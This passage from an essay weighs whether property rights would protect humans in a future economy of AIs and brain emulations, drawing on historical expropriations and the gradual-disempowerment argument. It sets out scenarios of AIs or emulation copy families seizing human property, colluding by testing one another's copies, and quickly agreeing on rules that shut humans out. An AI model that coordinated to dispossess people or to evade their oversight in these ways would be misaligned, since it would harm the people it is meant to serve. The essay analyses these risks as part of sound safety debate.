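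Assadi guesses there is about an even chance that $r$ has exceeded one in recent AI research. But supplies of chips and data were also growing, and he puts the chance of runaway progress without that growth at 5 to 10 percent. He expected AIs to join the economy gradually, partly because the models of January 2026 could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. OpenAI's figures showed that AI agents improved quickly later that year, so such gaps in ability are less reassuring than they were.

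Property rights might also end up limited to minds far better than humans at making and keeping agreements. Assadi doubts that AIs will ever act as a single group. Even rational parties fail to agree when they have secrets or cannot commit to future actions. Neural networks are too opaque for AIs to prove their honesty by exchanging code, and if two AIs jointly built a third to enforce a treaty, either might hide a back door in it. He also notes that an ice cream seller on a beach understands very little of how Amazon works, yet Amazon does not rob him. However, a government much stronger than Amazon protects the seller, which weakens the example.

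Filan drew a comparison with animals, which people cage and eat. Assadi replied, borrowing from Katja Grace, that people would happily pay ants to clean the insides of pipes, but ants, unlike humans, cannot understand an offer. Filan answered that future AIs might have ways of cooperating that humans cannot grasp. He added that people could already worry that AIs will one day treat humans as humans treat pigs, yet most still eat pork. Assadi replied that pigs do not keep any agreement against killing, and that most people have never thought about the comparison. Filan's example still suggests that fear of a distant successor may do little to change how people behave.

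The third alternative is a rule that only AIs may own property. Assadi notes that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and he sees no reason why coalitions should not include both humans and AIs. He thinks slavery would change that by giving all AIs a shared grievance. He points to the slave revolt in which rebels crucified captured Romans, and to the massacre of the French in Haiti in 1804. He argues that giving AIs rights makes the distinction between AIs and humans less important. But that distinction would still be very easy to write into a law that took humans' property without a war.

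One seizure of human property could also set off others. Filan imagined that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some, and that once one does, the next has less reason to hold back. If a hundred AIs act independently, the chance that at least one makes the first seizure is 39 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought AIs might police one another. He put the overall risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent with property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

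### What the historical cases show

Assadi supports his argument with a thought experiment about Alaska and several historical episodes. As he describes them, they are good evidence that abolishing property is ruinous, but weaker evidence that a rich and idle minority would be safe.

Everything in Alaska apart from federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, and Alaskans could not win a war to stop them. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere. But the property is worth only about $3,000 to each other American, and is less than 1 percent of the country's wealth. Even a slight fear of being next outweighs a gain that small. Alaskans also work, vote and have relatives in other states. Humans in Hanson's economy would at first own a far larger share and have fewer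 such ties.

Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry, took peasants' crops and banned private trade. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60 percent of their people. A world war and a civil war caused part of that collapse. The policy also threatened almost everyone's property, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a seizure aimed at a single group. Fear of economic ruin deters only people who expect it, and the Bolsheviks went ahead because they expected the policy to succeed. Lenin predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within half a year.

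The Cherokees are the most worrying case for humans. President Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needs much less land, and then give up most of the land this freed in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokees took up modern farming and set up a government modelled on the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Jackson's administration broke its treaties and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the wars that followed were costly.

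Those costs did not protect the Cherokees, and the removal did not make settlers doubt the titles to their own farms. The Cherokees held their land under treaties, so the government could break its promises to them without weakening the law that protected everyone else. This supports Hanson's warning that humans need to hold property under the same law as their more powerful neighbours. Assadi thinks Jefferson's plan was economically rational, but he estimates that it would have left the tribes with perhaps only a tenth of their land.

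Assadi regards Tasmania as the closest thing to a rational total expropriation. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population lost many of its technologies. British settlers found no central authority to bargain with. They killed many of the Tasmanians and sent most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where they gradually died. Descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters are still alive. Assadi stresses that the technological gap was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. The case supports bringing AIs into human law early, but it cannot show whether shared law would hold if an equally large gap opened later.

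Assadi replies that most conquerors have not taken everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule. An adviser persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture. But in all these cases the conquered could pay taxes or help to govern, and humans with no useful work could do neither.

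### Losing influence without a seizure

Humans could keep all their property and still lose control of their future. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of its income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AIs do all this work, voting may continue, but politicians will have much less to lose by ignoring voters.

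Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could also come to depend less on its citizens. Paying everyone a generous income would not solve the problem, because people would then rely on a government that no longer depended on them.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans live well but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which humans struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Suppose a retired couple owns a house on land worth $200,000 and pays a property tax of 1 percent, or $2,000 a year. If companies want land for data centres and its price rises a hundredfold, the tax becomes $200,000 a year, even though nobody has stolen from the couple or changed the law. The couple could sell for $20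 million, but everywhere else they might live would also have become more expensive.

Both proposals have a serious gap. AIs that needed secure property would have reason to keep courts honest and titles valid, but not to keep land cheap or laws simple enough for humans to follow. Secure titles also would not protect people like Ana, who own nothing.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people would organise and fight back, perhaps before the technology arrived. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. Both are probably right about different periods. Opposition has the best chance of succeeding early, because a general strike is a powerful threat while humans do most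 of the work but nearly useless once they do almost none of it.

Early opposition might also make shared law harder to establish. Several American states have already passed laws against AI personhood, which would hinder both Assadi's plan and Salib and Goldstein's. If Assadi is right about slavery, such laws make conflict more likely once AIs have lasting goals of their own.

### What changes when the workers are emulations

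Salib and Goldstein's argument applies poorly to emulations. An emulation can do whatever the person it came from could do, for little more than its running costs, so humans would have less to offer it than they might offer an AI with very different strengths.

Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs an unrestricted right to reproduce, because AIs could soon outnumber humans and because copies that coordinate easily might no longer have reason to keep the peace. Hanson's economy depends on this kind of copying. Salib and Goldstein add that copies with identical goals are best described as one decision-maker, which would make each united copy family a single player.

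Assadi's argument fits emulations better than AI systems. Emulations would start with memories of owning homes, signing contracts and expecting courts to be fair, and their families might have been used to living under law for generations. An emulated programmer like Alice, who hopes to retire, has an obvious reason to protect people who live on savings. An AI would have to derive such a reason from its goals, and might have no wish to go on existing after its work was done.

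Human psychology also brings dangers. Assadi concedes that property rights offer little protection against a mind that sees humans as Jackson saw Native Americans. Filan asked whether an AI with random goals might even be safer than one with human values, since it would be very unlikely to hate humans in particular. Assadi found this plausible, though he does not believe it. Emulations would inherit the human capacity for group loyalty and contempt for outsiders, and the first ones might remember humans treating them as property.

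Copy families could overcome some of the obstacles that Assadi expects to keep AIs divided. He mentioned that someone choosing a business partner would love to simulate that person in a thousand situations to see whether they cheat. Before agreeing to rob humans, the leaders of two families could do this by lending each other copies of themselves and testing whether the other would keep its word. Humans could run the same tests before trusting a family, but only if the family agreed and the humans controlled a computer on which to run them.

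Speed would make an emulations-only rule even easier to agree on. The convention that drafted the American constitution in 1787 met for just under four months. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed could hold an equally long convention in under three hours of human time. Hanson counted on the victims hearing of a plan early, but humans would hear of this one only if some of the emulations taking part warned them. Even then, they might not have time to call a meeting before they had to respond.
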